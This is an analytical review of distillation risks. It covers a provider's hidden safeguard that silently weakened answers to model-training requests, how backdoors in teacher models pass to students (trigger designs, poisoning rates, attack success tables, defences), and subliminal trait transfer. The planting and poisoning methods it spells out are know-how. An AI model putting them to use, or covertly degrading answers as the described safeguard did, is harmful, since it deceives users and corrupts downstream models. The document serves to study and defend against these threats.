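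Anthropic's tests show a similar effect. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at the command line, Anthropic reports 88.0 per cent for Mythos 5, 84.3 for Fable 5 and 82.7 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 per cent of trials. If those trials had been typical, switching should have lowered the score by about a fifth of Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8, or 1.1 points, but Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5. Some of the extra drop may be due to chance. The classifiers may also have flagged the tasks on which Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 differ most, or changing models partway through a task may lower performance.

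In all these cases, the evaluators could tell from a refusal or a log entry which results to separate. With the silent safeguard, they would have had a single score and no way to separate the affected results. Test questions about building language models would have been the most likely to trigger the safeguard, so results for that ability would have been the least reliable.

#### Few honest users are affected

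Anthropic estimates that the safeguard would change only a small share of requests, 0.03 per cent of traffic, but this estimate does not measure how many of the affected users were honest. The figure would be the same if every affected request came from an academic researcher.

The average also doesn't show how much the safeguard could affect a few customers. Suppose 10,000 organisations send 100 requests each, and the safeguard weakens the answers to 0.03 per cent of those million requests, or 300. If all 300 come from 0.1 per cent of the organisations, those ten customers receive weakened answers to 30 per cent of their combined 1,000 requests. The real share would be lower if those customers used the model more than average, and higher if there were fewer of them.

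Such customers pay for Fable 5 and get worse work without knowing it. They may abandon a good idea because the model implemented it badly. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, objected specifically to degrading performance "without telling the user". Interconnects called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI".

Anthropic had other reasons for limiting these requests. Its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models, and a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards also protect the US lead in chips and the software that runs on them. Openly refusing the requests would serve these aims equally well, so the case for hiding the safeguard depends mainly on the difficulty of stopping people from probing a visible one.

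That case is stronger when a provider identifies an account by evidence other than the topic of its questions, such as shared payment details or a known network of proxies, because honest customers are then less likely to be wrongly flagged. It is weaker when a classifier reacts to the topic, as it did here, because many honest customers ask about the same topics.

### What a promise of visibility covers

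Under the revised policy, Anthropic told customers they would see a notice every time the safeguard acted. If a trainer uses the official API with its default settings, flagged prompts then leave gaps in the training data instead of weaker answers. The trainer can count these gaps, but they can still matter because the student model may get no training examples on a whole subject.

If the trainer has chosen automatic fallback, Opus 4.8 answers the prompts that the original teacher does not, and the response records the switch. Many training sets keep only the prompt and the text of the answer, so the record is lost and the student learns from two teachers without anyone noticing. A trainer should save the whole response and decide later what to do with the answers from Opus 4.8. Someone who buys through a reseller may never receive the record, because the reseller controls what it passes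 on.

A notice is good evidence that a safeguard took effect. A missing notice shows that the answer wasn't changed only if the provider reports every change, and a customer can't confirm that from the answers. Anthropic's promise also covers only its own safeguards, and neither Anthropic nor any other provider has to keep the same policy for its next model. Anthropic does have more reason not to return secretly to its old policy now that it has publicly reversed it, since a leak would damage its reputation more the second time.

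The criticism in June began with a passage in the system card, not with customers who noticed worse answers. Without that passage, a general test would probably have found nothing. With 0.03 per cent of requests affected, a random sample of 1,000 from all traffic would have about a 26 per cent chance of including an affected one, and the tester would still have to distinguish its answer from an ordinary bad one.

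A trainer can do better by scoring the teacher separately on each sensitive subject, using a trusted check set. If the teacher does well on general programming but badly on training pipelines, the trainer should leave its answers about pipelines out of the training data. The score can't show whether the provider weakened those answers or the teacher was bad at the subject.

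## Teachers with hidden triggers

A teacher with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, which may be a rare word, a phrase or a small pattern of pixels. An attacker plants the backdoor by training the model on two tasks at once. For an image classifier $T$, a trigger $\delta$ and a target class $t$, training lowers

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,L(T(x),\,y) + L(T(x+\delta),\,t)\,\big]$$

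where $L$ is the cross-entropy. The first term teaches the correct answer $y$ for an ordinary image $x$, and the second teaches the answer $t$ for any image that contains the trigger. Because of the first term, a backdoored teacher can do as well on a trusted check set as a clean one.

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is how often a model shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, and the false trigger rate, which is how often it does so without the trigger. A backdoor has reached the student only if the student's attack success rate is clearly higher than its false trigger rate.

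There is a simple argument that a student trained on ordinary prompts is safe:

1. The trigger is rare, so the trainer's prompts don't contain it.
2. Without the trigger, the teacher answers as a clean model would.
3. The planted behaviour therefore never appears in the training data, and the student can't learn it.

The first premise depends on where the prompts come from. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of containing it. But an attacker may be able to add prompts containing the trigger to a public dataset. A trigger can also be a topic, which might be rare in general but common in the trainer's field. The second premise can fail even if every answer looks normal, because a teacher's probabilities can shift without changing the text it writes.

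### Rare triggers and common words

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six existing backdoors in Llama 2 models. Each backdoor made its model answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. They trained the students by logit distillation on Alpaca, a public set of instructions in which the triggers hardly ever occur. No student's attack success rate exceeded 5.7 per cent or was more than 3 percentage points above its false trigger rate.

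Five of the six teachers responded to their own triggers only 10 to 37 per cent of the time, so they had little to pass on. The sixth teacher responded 93.3 per cent of the time and its student only 2.0 per cent, so this pair is better evidence for the simple argument.

De Muri and colleagues then tried a trigger that combines several words, each common in the prompts but rarely found together. The full combination almost never turns up during distillation, so the teacher's answers look normal. But a single one of the words already moves the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour, and a student that trains on those probabilities learns the connection. The table gives the results for two planted behaviours, in per cent:

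| Teacher → student | Planted behaviour | Teacher with trigger | Student with trigger | Student without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | Answers harmful requests | 98.4 | 63.3 | 45.3 |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | Answers harmful requests | 96.3 | 25.3 | 5.1 |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | Answers harmful requests | 98.1 | 20.7 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | Answers in French | 82.9 | 49.7 | 1.7 |
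| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | Answers in French | 89.8 | 62.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | Answers in French | 89.8 | 68.6 | 3.3 |

The French backdoor transferred clearly in all three pairs. The results for harmful requests were mixed. The Mistral student answered them as often without the trigger as with it, so it became more likely to answer such requests overall but didn't acquire a backdoor.

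The attack also worked better when the attacker had guessed the trainer's prompts. In the main experiment with harmful requests, a Llama 3.1 teacher with 8 billion parameters had a trigger chosen for the Alpaca dataset. When the trigger was present, its 3-billion-parameter student answered 23.9 per cent of the harmful requests after training on Alpaca, but only 7.8 per cent after training on a public set of conversations and 8.9 per cent after training on a public set of programming tasks. Without the trigger, the last two rates were 2.2 and 2.3 per cent, so a weaker backdoor had still transferred. When the attacker prepared for all three datasets, the triggered rate for the student trained on conversations rose to 59.9 per cent.

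### Text and probabilities compared

All of De Muri and colleagues' students learned from probabilities, which a black-box trainer seldom gets in full. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared text and probabilities directly. (They describe De Muri and colleagues' experiments as distillation on text, which is a mistake.)

The teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, refused any request that contained a trigger. The students were the original versions of these two models and a smaller model from each family. The training text was either the teacher's answers to 3,000 ordinary questions or 3,000 lists of numbers it had written. For each kind of text, one student trained on the text itself and another on the teacher's 1,000 highest-scoring tokens at each position in that text, which made four channels in all.

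Mansurov and colleagues tried a rare word, two arbitrary numbers and a combination of common words as triggers. The teachers refused 98.5 to 100 per cent of triggered prompts. With the common words as the trigger, the students refused the following percentages:

| Student | Before training | Text, numbers | Probabilities, numbers | Text, questions | Probabilities, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
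| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

Students trained on text refused 0 to 3 per cent of these prompts. Across all four triggers, they averaged 1.72 per cent, slightly less than the untrained models' 2.19 per cent. Students trained on probabilities averaged 20.47 per cent.

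A made-up example shows why the two forms of training can differ. Suppose that one common word raises the chance that the teacher begins its answer with a refusal from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, and that 1,000 of the trainer's prompts contain this word. The text will include one refusal on average, with a 37 per cent chance of none. The probabilities will show the tenfold increase on all 1,000 prompts.

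The rare word and the two numbers also transferred through probabilities to some extent. On ordinary questions, students refused 6.5 to 46.0 per cent of prompts with one of these triggers. The rate was 41.5 per cent for Gemma-4B with the rare word, which had failed to transfer in one of De Muri and colleagues' tests. The planted behaviour may explain the difference, since it is probably easier to teach a cautious model to refuse than to help with harmful requests.

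Some of these students may also have learned something broader than the backdoor. When one was asked for the best five countries to visit, with a trigger number inserted in the request, it declined and suggested that the year was a typing error. Mansurov and colleagues didn't insert other odd words for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the effect was specific to the trigger. Refusals like this are hard to recognise as signs of a backdoor because they look like reasonable complaints about a garbled prompt.

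### Test questions the student never saw

Mansurov and colleagues used the same four channels to find out whether a student can benefit from test questions that were in only its teacher's training data. They trained teachers on GPQA, including the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and tested the students on those 198. The students' training data contained no GPQA questions.

This knowledge did pass through text. Gemma-4B rose from 29.29 to 35.86 per cent after training on its teacher's answers to ordinary questions. The average gain over the four students was 4.81 points with those answers and 3.17 with lists of numbers. (Other traits can pass through unrelated data as well.)

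Some of these gains are very small. With 198 questions and a score near 30 per cent, the sampling error is about 3 points, and guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. Gemma-4B answered 13 more questions correctly. Most of the experiments were also run only once.

As a control, Mansurov and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on the outputs of a clean teacher that had never trained on the test. They did the same for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Before distillation, the student scored 26.26 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 50.00 on ARC-Challenge:

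| Channel | GPQA, clean teacher | GPQA, trained teacher | ARC, clean teacher | ARC, trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, numbers | 28.28 | 29.80 | 47.44 | 56.31 |
| Probabilities, numbers | 28.28 | 29.29 | 51.96 | 55.46 |
| Text, questions | 26.26 | 31.31 | 49.23 | 57.25 |
| Probabilities, questions | 25.76 | 29.80 | 48.98 | 56.66 |

For GPQA with lists of numbers, the trained teacher's advantage over the clean one is only two or three questions, which could easily be chance. The ARC results are more convincing, because the differences are mostly about 8 points on a test with more than a thousand questions. But the teacher in that experiment had trained only on separate practice questions, so the student gained skill at the task rather than leaked answers. The Gemma students' ARC scores barely moved, and five of the eight fell slightly. Training on ARC hadn't improved their teacher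 either, as it scored 89.42 per cent before training and 88.57 per cent after.

The control doesn't separate knowledge of particular questions from general practice at multiple choice. A teacher trained on a different multiple-choice test would help tell them apart.

Still, the contrast with backdoors makes sense, because training on a test probably changes a teacher's output a little on every prompt, so that thousands of ordinary answers carry some of the change, whereas a backdoor changes the output mostly when the trigger is present. The result also matters to a trainer who measures progress with public tests, since a student's score can be inflated even if its training data contain no test questions. Using a trusted, unpublished check set avoids this.

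### When the prompts contain the trigger

If some of the trainer's prompts do contain the trigger, the teacher's responses will include the planted behaviour, and a student trained on that text can learn the backdoor. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put a rare two-letter string into 150 of 3,000 prompts. The teachers, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, gave a fixed refusal to prompts containing the string.

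When the trigger string came at the end of the prompt, Qwen students trained only on the teacher's text refused 62 per cent of triggered prompts, while those also trained on the teacher's probabilities refused 95 per cent. With 60 triggered prompts instead of 150, Qwen students trained on both hardly distinguished the trigger from other strings.

Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, on human-written answers plus the 150 triggered prompts, each paired with the refusal. The Qwen student refused only about 10 per cent of triggered prompts, but the Llama and Gemma students refused 87 to 93 per cent. An attacker who can add both prompts and answers to a dataset therefore may not need a backdoored teacher.

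The Qwen result is odd, because the 150 poisoned examples were identical with and without the teacher. The difference must come from the other 2,850 answers, which contain no trigger. Sumit and colleagues suggest that text by a related model is easier for a student to fit than human text, which may leave the student more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. They haven't tested this explanation.

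A student's backdoor can also differ from its teacher's. Sumit and colleagues measured this as selectivity,

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

where $A$ is the rate of refusal with the real trigger and $C_j$ the rate with one of six other two-letter strings. The Qwen teachers trained with the trigger at the end refused 99.5 per cent of prompts with the trigger and 99.0 per cent with another string, so their selectivity was almost zero. Their students refused 95.0 and 43.7 per cent, which makes $S$ about 0.51. Distillation had made the backdoor narrower. When the trigger stood at a random place in the prompt, every student was less selective than its teacher.

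The trigger's position in the prompt also matters. Three Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end also responded to it in the middle, 44 to 89 per cent of the time. Their students, whose training prompts also had the trigger at the end, responded to it 85 to 88 per cent of the time there but only 10 to 14 per cent of the time in the middle. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing several positions and control strings, which is useful to researchers who planted the trigger themselves. Someone with an unverified teacher doesn't know which string to test, and there are proofs that queries can't find some backdoors.

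When students trained on no triggered prompts, Sumit and colleagues found selectivity within 0.004 of zero in all three families, even though those students trained partly on probabilities. This agrees with De Muri and colleagues' result for rare triggers. But Sumit and colleagues counted only the exact refusal sentence. When Mansurov and colleagues scored their own students in a similar way, every student got 0 per cent, including one that refused 85.5 per cent of triggered prompts in different wording. Sumit and colleagues may therefore have missed some transfer.

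### On-policy distillation

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, studied student models that write their own answers and learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to them. The training data contained no answers written to show the planted behaviour. About 50 triggered prompts in 10,000 produced attack success rates of 31.7 to 71.7 per cent, depending on the models. The largest teacher had 32 billion parameters.

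With the trigger in 2 per cent of prompts, they compared four methods using the same Llama model as teacher and student. The planted behaviour was answering harmful requests, and the rates are in per cent:

| Method | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2 | 15.8 |
| Teacher's text | 56.7 | 6.7 |
| Probabilities for the teacher's text, forward KL | 61.7 | 8.3 |
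| Probabilities for the teacher's text, reverse KL | 53.3 | 16.7 |

On-policy distillation transferred the most. The other three methods differed by no more than the variation from run to run, so text was about as effective as probabilities once the prompts contained the trigger.

Fu and colleagues removed all harmful answers before the teacher scored them, and the backdoor still transferred, so the transfer doesn't require the teacher to reinforce harmful answers that the student occasionally writes. They also gave the student the average of the teacher's log probabilities for the triggered and clean versions of each prompt. This removed the difference between the two versions, and the student's rates with and without the trigger became almost equal, which shows that the backdoor depends on that difference.

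The experiments don't cover the black-box version of on-policy training, in which the teacher only grades the student's answers.

Other planted behaviours would be harder to notice than help with a harmful request. In one test, the trigger made the teacher label positive texts as negative, and the on-policy students learned to do the same with more than 90 per cent success. If such a teacher mislabelled 2 per cent of a training set, the errors would look like ordinary mistakes.

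### Synthetic images and poisoned inputs

Work on image classifiers had already shown that the choice of distillation inputs affects whether a backdoor transfers. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, distilled teachers with ten different backdoors. Clean images from the teacher's own task didn't transfer the backdoors. With three methods that don't use such images, between three and eight of the ten backdoors worked in the student more than 90 per cent of the time.

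Two of those methods generate images on which teacher and student disagree as much as possible. At first, only the teacher responds to the trigger, so images containing something like it produce large disagreements, and the search may create them by accident. The third method uses patches cut from one unrelated picture. It doesn't search for triggers, yet some backdoors still passed to the student, so Hong and colleagues concluded that the teacher's soft labels transmitted them. They didn't test hard labels, the only output many black-box trainers get.

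Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) showed in *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation* that a clean teacher doesn't guarantee a clean student either. They distilled one image classifier into another of the same design, using the usual two-part loss with weight $\lambda$ on the teacher's outputs and $1-\lambda$ on the dataset's labels.

In ordinary poisoning, the attacker adds images that contain a trigger and have the wrong label. On CIFAR-100, the student's attack success rate fell from over 80 per cent at $\lambda = 0$ to close to zero at $\lambda = 1$, because a clean teacher ignores the trigger and gives the correct label. Relabelling every image with a clean teacher therefore removes this kind of poison.

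Wu and colleagues got around this by also altering the images slightly so that the clean teacher misclassified them. The student then learned to associate the trigger with the wrong class, and at test time the trigger alone was enough to cause the error. The attack success rate stayed above 70 per cent at every value of $\lambda$. On CIFAR-10, adding poisoned copies of a tenth of the images in one class, about 1 per cent of the training set, gave a success rate of roughly 75 per cent. The attacker calculated the alterations from the teacher's own weights, so an attacker who doesn't know which teacher the trainer will use would probably have more trouble.

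### Defences against backdoors

The first part of Hong and colleagues' defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD), shuffles the channels in the teacher's last layers and checks whether its prediction for an image changes. A backdoor relies on only a few channels, so the predicted label tends to stay the same for a triggered image and change for an ordinary one. The method then avoids generating suspicious images or gives them less weight. Shuffling the channels requires access to the teacher's weights.

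The second part needs only the student. It looks for a small change $\delta$ to the input that alters the student's output as much as possible, then trains the student to give the same output with and without the change:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(x_i\mid\theta)\,\|\,S(x_i+\delta\mid\theta)\big)$$

A black-box trainer could therefore use this half. It suits small patterns in images, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to words.

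For language models, Fu and colleagues propose replacing uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms. The teacher gives its probabilities for both the original and the rewritten prompt, and wherever these differ by more than a threshold, the student trains on those for the rewritten one. They compared this with four older defences in the on-policy experiment:

| Defence | With trigger | Without trigger |
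|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 15.8 |
| Synonyms and threshold | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| ONION, which removes out-of-place words | 30.8 | 21.7 |
| Fine-mixing | 40.8 | 23.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 50.8 | 25.0 |
| Further training on clean data | 55.0 | 31.7 |

The new method had the lowest rates, but ONION left about the same gap between triggered and clean prompts, 9 points compared with 10. Stricter thresholds also made the student less capable. Lowering the threshold from 0.02 to 0.0025 reduced its MMLU score from 64.3 to 59.8 per cent.

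The synonym method needs the teacher's probabilities, but a black-box trainer can use the four older methods because they work on the prompts or the student. The trainer could also send the teacher only the rewritten prompts, though Fu and colleagues didn't test this. The rewriting doesn't change common words, so it would probably miss a trigger like De Muri and colleagues'.

### Which prompts and which access matter most

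The following table brings together the language-model results for students trained on a fixed set of answers. The figures are attack success rates in per cent:

| Trainer's prompts | Student trained on text | Student trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger; the trigger is a rare word or number | 0–2.5 (Mansurov and colleagues) | 0.7–5.7 (De Muri and colleagues); 6.5–46.0 (Mansurov and colleagues) |
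| Some of the trigger's common words, rarely all together | 0–3.0 (Mansurov and colleagues) | 19.0–85.5 (Mansurov and colleagues) |
| Full trigger in 2% of prompts | 56.7 (Fu and colleagues) | 53.3–61.7 (Fu and colleagues) |
| Full trigger in 5% of prompts | 62 (Sumit and colleagues) | 95 (Sumit and colleagues) |

The source of the prompts matters most to a black-box trainer. In these experiments, when the full trigger was absent from the prompts, students trained on the teacher's text learned essentially nothing of the backdoor, while students trained on its output probabilities did learn it. If the trigger appears in even a few per cent of prompts, text is enough to transfer the backdoor. The safest method measured so far is to train on the teacher's text responses to prompts that no attacker could have influenced. Prompts supplied by the teacher's publisher are the worst choice, because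 the same party may control both the trigger and how often it appears.

The evidence about distilling on text without the trigger comes mainly from one study of four small students and a planted refusal. It doesn't cover triggers that occur naturally in the trainer's work. One of De Muri and colleagues' six backdoors was triggered by any mention of a certain company. This backdoor didn't transfer when the training prompts were general instructions, but someone building a model to answer questions about that company would include the trigger in nearly every prompt.

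## Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher's text seldom passes on a backdoor unless the prompts contain the trigger. A general preference needs no trigger and can pass through unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. In their best-known experiment, a teacher that favoured owls wrote only lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

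### The number experiment

Most follow-up studies use much the same procedure. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, run it as follows:

1. They give a model a system prompt telling it that it loves, say, cats. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
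4. They train a fresh copy of the same model on these answers, without the teacher's system prompt.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways and count the answers that contain "cat".

Other groups also train a control student on numbers from the model without the preference, because training on numbers can by itself change a model's answers.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that Cloud and colleagues' students named the owl 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Animals are only a convenient test, and Cloud and colleagues also found that broadly misaligned teachers passed on their behaviour through numbers, even after a filter removed numbers with negative associations.

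Skills can also pass through unrelated data. Mansurov and colleagues' teachers passed on benchmark knowledge through lists of numbers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher learned to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy and then answered unrelated instructions. A student copy trained on those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from about 27 to 44 per cent, while the control stayed at 26.6 per cent.

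The effect differs greatly between models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, all found it in at least one open model. These are the results when teacher and student are the same model:

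| Model | Transfer through numbers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Strong; "cat" rose from 2.0 to 67.7 per cent (Blank and colleagues) |
| Gemma 3 4B | Present but weaker (Blank and colleagues; van der Weijden and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Almost none (Nief and colleagues); present for some animals (Blank and colleagues) |
| OLMo 3 7B | Present for some animals (Blank and colleagues) |
| Ministral 8B | Almost none (van der Weijden and colleagues) |
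| Pythia 160M | Present in most runs (Tang and colleagues) |

Results also vary between preferences within the same model. Van der Weijden and colleagues' Qwen control named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06 per cent of answers, while the student of a Trump-favouring teacher did so in about 78 per cent. But students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers did.

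### Why a shared starting point matters

A short calculation shows why unrelated data can carry a trait at all. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a model's logits for input $x$ when its weights are $\theta$. Teacher and student both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher then changes by a small amount $\Delta$. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$, the teacher's logits shift by about $J(x)\Delta$. The student lowers the squared difference from the teacher,

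$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big\|f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_0+\Delta)\big\|^2$$

One gradient step from $\theta_0$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

$$s \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta\big]$$

and the inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^\top s \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big\|J(x)\Delta\big\|^2 \ge 0$$

The inner product of the student's step with the teacher's change is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. The inner product is zero only if the change doesn't affect the teacher's logits on any training input. With the cross-entropy loss used for text, the square becomes the variance of the shifts $J(x)\Delta$ across tokens, which can't be negative either.

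Moving towards the teacher's weights gives the student the trait if the teacher acquired it by a small gradient step, but not necessarily otherwise. Suppose $g(\theta)$ measures the trait and the teacher's step is $\Delta = \epsilon\nabla g$. The student's step $s$ then changes $g$ by about $\nabla g^\top s = \Delta^\top s/\epsilon$, which can't be negative because the student moves towards the teacher.

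Suppose a model has two weights and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the trait is its output on the input $(-1, 2)$. A gradient step that raises this output changes the teacher's weights by, say, $(-0.1, 0.2)$, and the trait rises by 0.5. The student trains only on the unrelated input $(1, 0)$, where the teacher's output has fallen by 0.1. With $\eta = 1$, the student's weights change by $(-0.1, 0)$, and its trait rises by 0.1. If the teacher's weights had instead changed by $(0.1, 0.1)$, its trait would have risen by 0.1, but the student's would have fallen by 0.1.

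The derivation stops holding in several situations:

- If the student starts from other weights, its own derivatives $J_S$ replace one of the two factors. The teacher's change then contributes $J_S^\top J_T\Delta$, which isn't a square and can point anywhere.
- If $\Delta$ is large, or the student has already taken many steps, the linear approximation may fail.
- If the student trains on sampled text, the result holds only on average, and a filter that discards some answers changes the average.
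- Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately, which can turn a positive inner product negative. LoRA can do the same, because it allows only some changes.

In most of the experiments, the teacher differs from the student only by a system prompt, so the two have the same weights. The derivation applies to these experiments only if some small change in weights would have about the same effect as the prompt.

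Blank and colleagues describe an experiment by Cloud and colleagues on small networks. A teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, and a student with the same starting weights learned only from three extra teacher outputs, separate from the ten for the digits. The student still classified more than half of the test digits correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

### What carries the preference

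In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed that entangled tokens cause the transfer. A language model has far more tokens than independent directions in which to adjust their probabilities, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". The teacher writes "087" more often, and the student learns to do the same, which also makes "owl" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues later removed entangled tokens from the training data, but the preference still passed to the student.

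Schrodi and colleagues attribute the effect to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, after "192, 437," a teacher that favours cats might write 3 and one that favours owls might write 5, though they would write the same digits at most other positions. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving divergence tokens out of the training loss mostly removes the transfer. This shows where the signal is in the data, but not how training on a 5 instead of a 3 makes a student favour owls.

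Blank and colleagues trace most of the effect to a single steering vector $v$ inside the model. They calculate it by comparing the teacher's average activations under its system prompt and under a neutral one, much as Ngo and Chattopadhyay calculate their style directions. Students hardly acquired the preference when the researchers removed $v$ from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, but did acquire it when they added $v$ and left out the cat prompt. Training gave the student a similar vector of its own, and cancelling that vector removed more than half of the behaviour, leaving the rest unexplained.

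The derivation can also apply approximately to prompted teachers, because adding a fixed vector to a model's activations is the same as changing a bias, which is one kind of weight.

Among 16 animals, a preference for an animal tended not to transfer if adding the vector directly worked poorly for that animal. This was the case for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. Tang and colleagues found the same correlation in Pythia, but it disappeared once they controlled for how strongly each teacher showed the preference. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence for the vector's role than the experiments that add and remove the vector.

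The accounts of Schrodi and Blank are compatible, since one describes where the signal is in the text and the other what the student learns from it. In small models, the frequency of each number may be enough to transfer the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a set of lists with a random draw, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. The new lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in a larger OLMo model.

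Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights of teacher and student, and trait transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This suggests that the signal depends more on arbitrary details of the weights than on any meaning in the numbers. The signal is also faint. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples, and treats the student's task as recovering the teacher's vector from noisy measurements.

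### How much depends on LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many directions the update can use, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. With too low or too high a rank, transfer was weak or absent. The table gives the percentage of answers that name the teacher's favourite animal, for Qwen2.5-7B:

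| Rank | Cat | Wolf | Eagle | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 16.6 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 10.9 |
| 32 | 12.3 | 50.4 | 21.1 | 16.1 |
| 64 | 10.6 | 46.3 | 35.3 | 21.4 |
| 128 | 1.4 | 37.1 | 71.9 | 13.5 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 0.9 |

(In the paper's text, the peaks for wolf and eagle are at rank 64, which doesn't match these figures.) The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

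Transfer also depended on the system prompt. The students trained with Qwen's default prompt, which names the model and its maker. At rank 8, the cat student answered "cat" 39.0 per cent of the time under that prompt, 2.6 per cent with no prompt and 1.0 per cent under one that called it ChatGPT. A wolf student trained under the ChatGPT prompt answered "wolf" 97.9 per cent of the time with that prompt and 0.9 per cent with Qwen's. Matching prompts didn't guarantee transfer, since cat students trained and tested under the ChatGPT prompt never exceeded 1.3 per cent. Nief and colleagues restored most of the effect by switching on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

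This makes the trait fragile but also easy to miss, because a trainer who tests the student under one system prompt and deploys it under another may never see the behaviour that users will see.

In reply to Nief and colleagues, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) attribute the inverted U to the learning rate in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues report a single rate, although low ranks need higher rates. When the rate was tuned for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256. After training on 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time.

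Feng and colleagues trace this to regularisation, meaning anything that restricts how freely training can fit the data, because restrictions other than LoRA also increased transfer. With 10,000 examples, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference, but a penalty on large weights raised it to about the level of an unpenalised rank-8 student or higher. Adding distinct examples also increased transfer, while repeating the same ones didn't. This held even under full fine-tuning, although it took orders of magnitude more data than rank 2 did. They chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each case, so an ordinary training run may show less.

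Tang and colleagues also saw transfer in Pythia under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. This counts against the claim that transfer requires LoRA, and against Blank and colleagues' claim that it requires an adaptive algorithm such as Adam. But the groups that tested Qwen agree that full fine-tuning on about 10,000 to 26,000 number lists transfers little or nothing, so full fine-tuning probably protects small projects fairly well. It may not protect projects as large as DeepSeek's, since nobody has shown that it would block a trait at that scale.

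### Teachers and students from different models

Changing the student's base model usually helps more. Blank and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 on numbers from a 7-billion-parameter teacher that favoured cats. The same-size student's preference for cats rose by 65.7 points, while the others' changed by between −3.7 and +0.7. When the teacher was Qwen and the student OLMo, or the reverse, preferences for cats, dogs and tigers rose by at most 1.3 points and mostly fell. The letter-counting skill in *Beyond Owls* didn't transfer to a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family, which scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 for its control.

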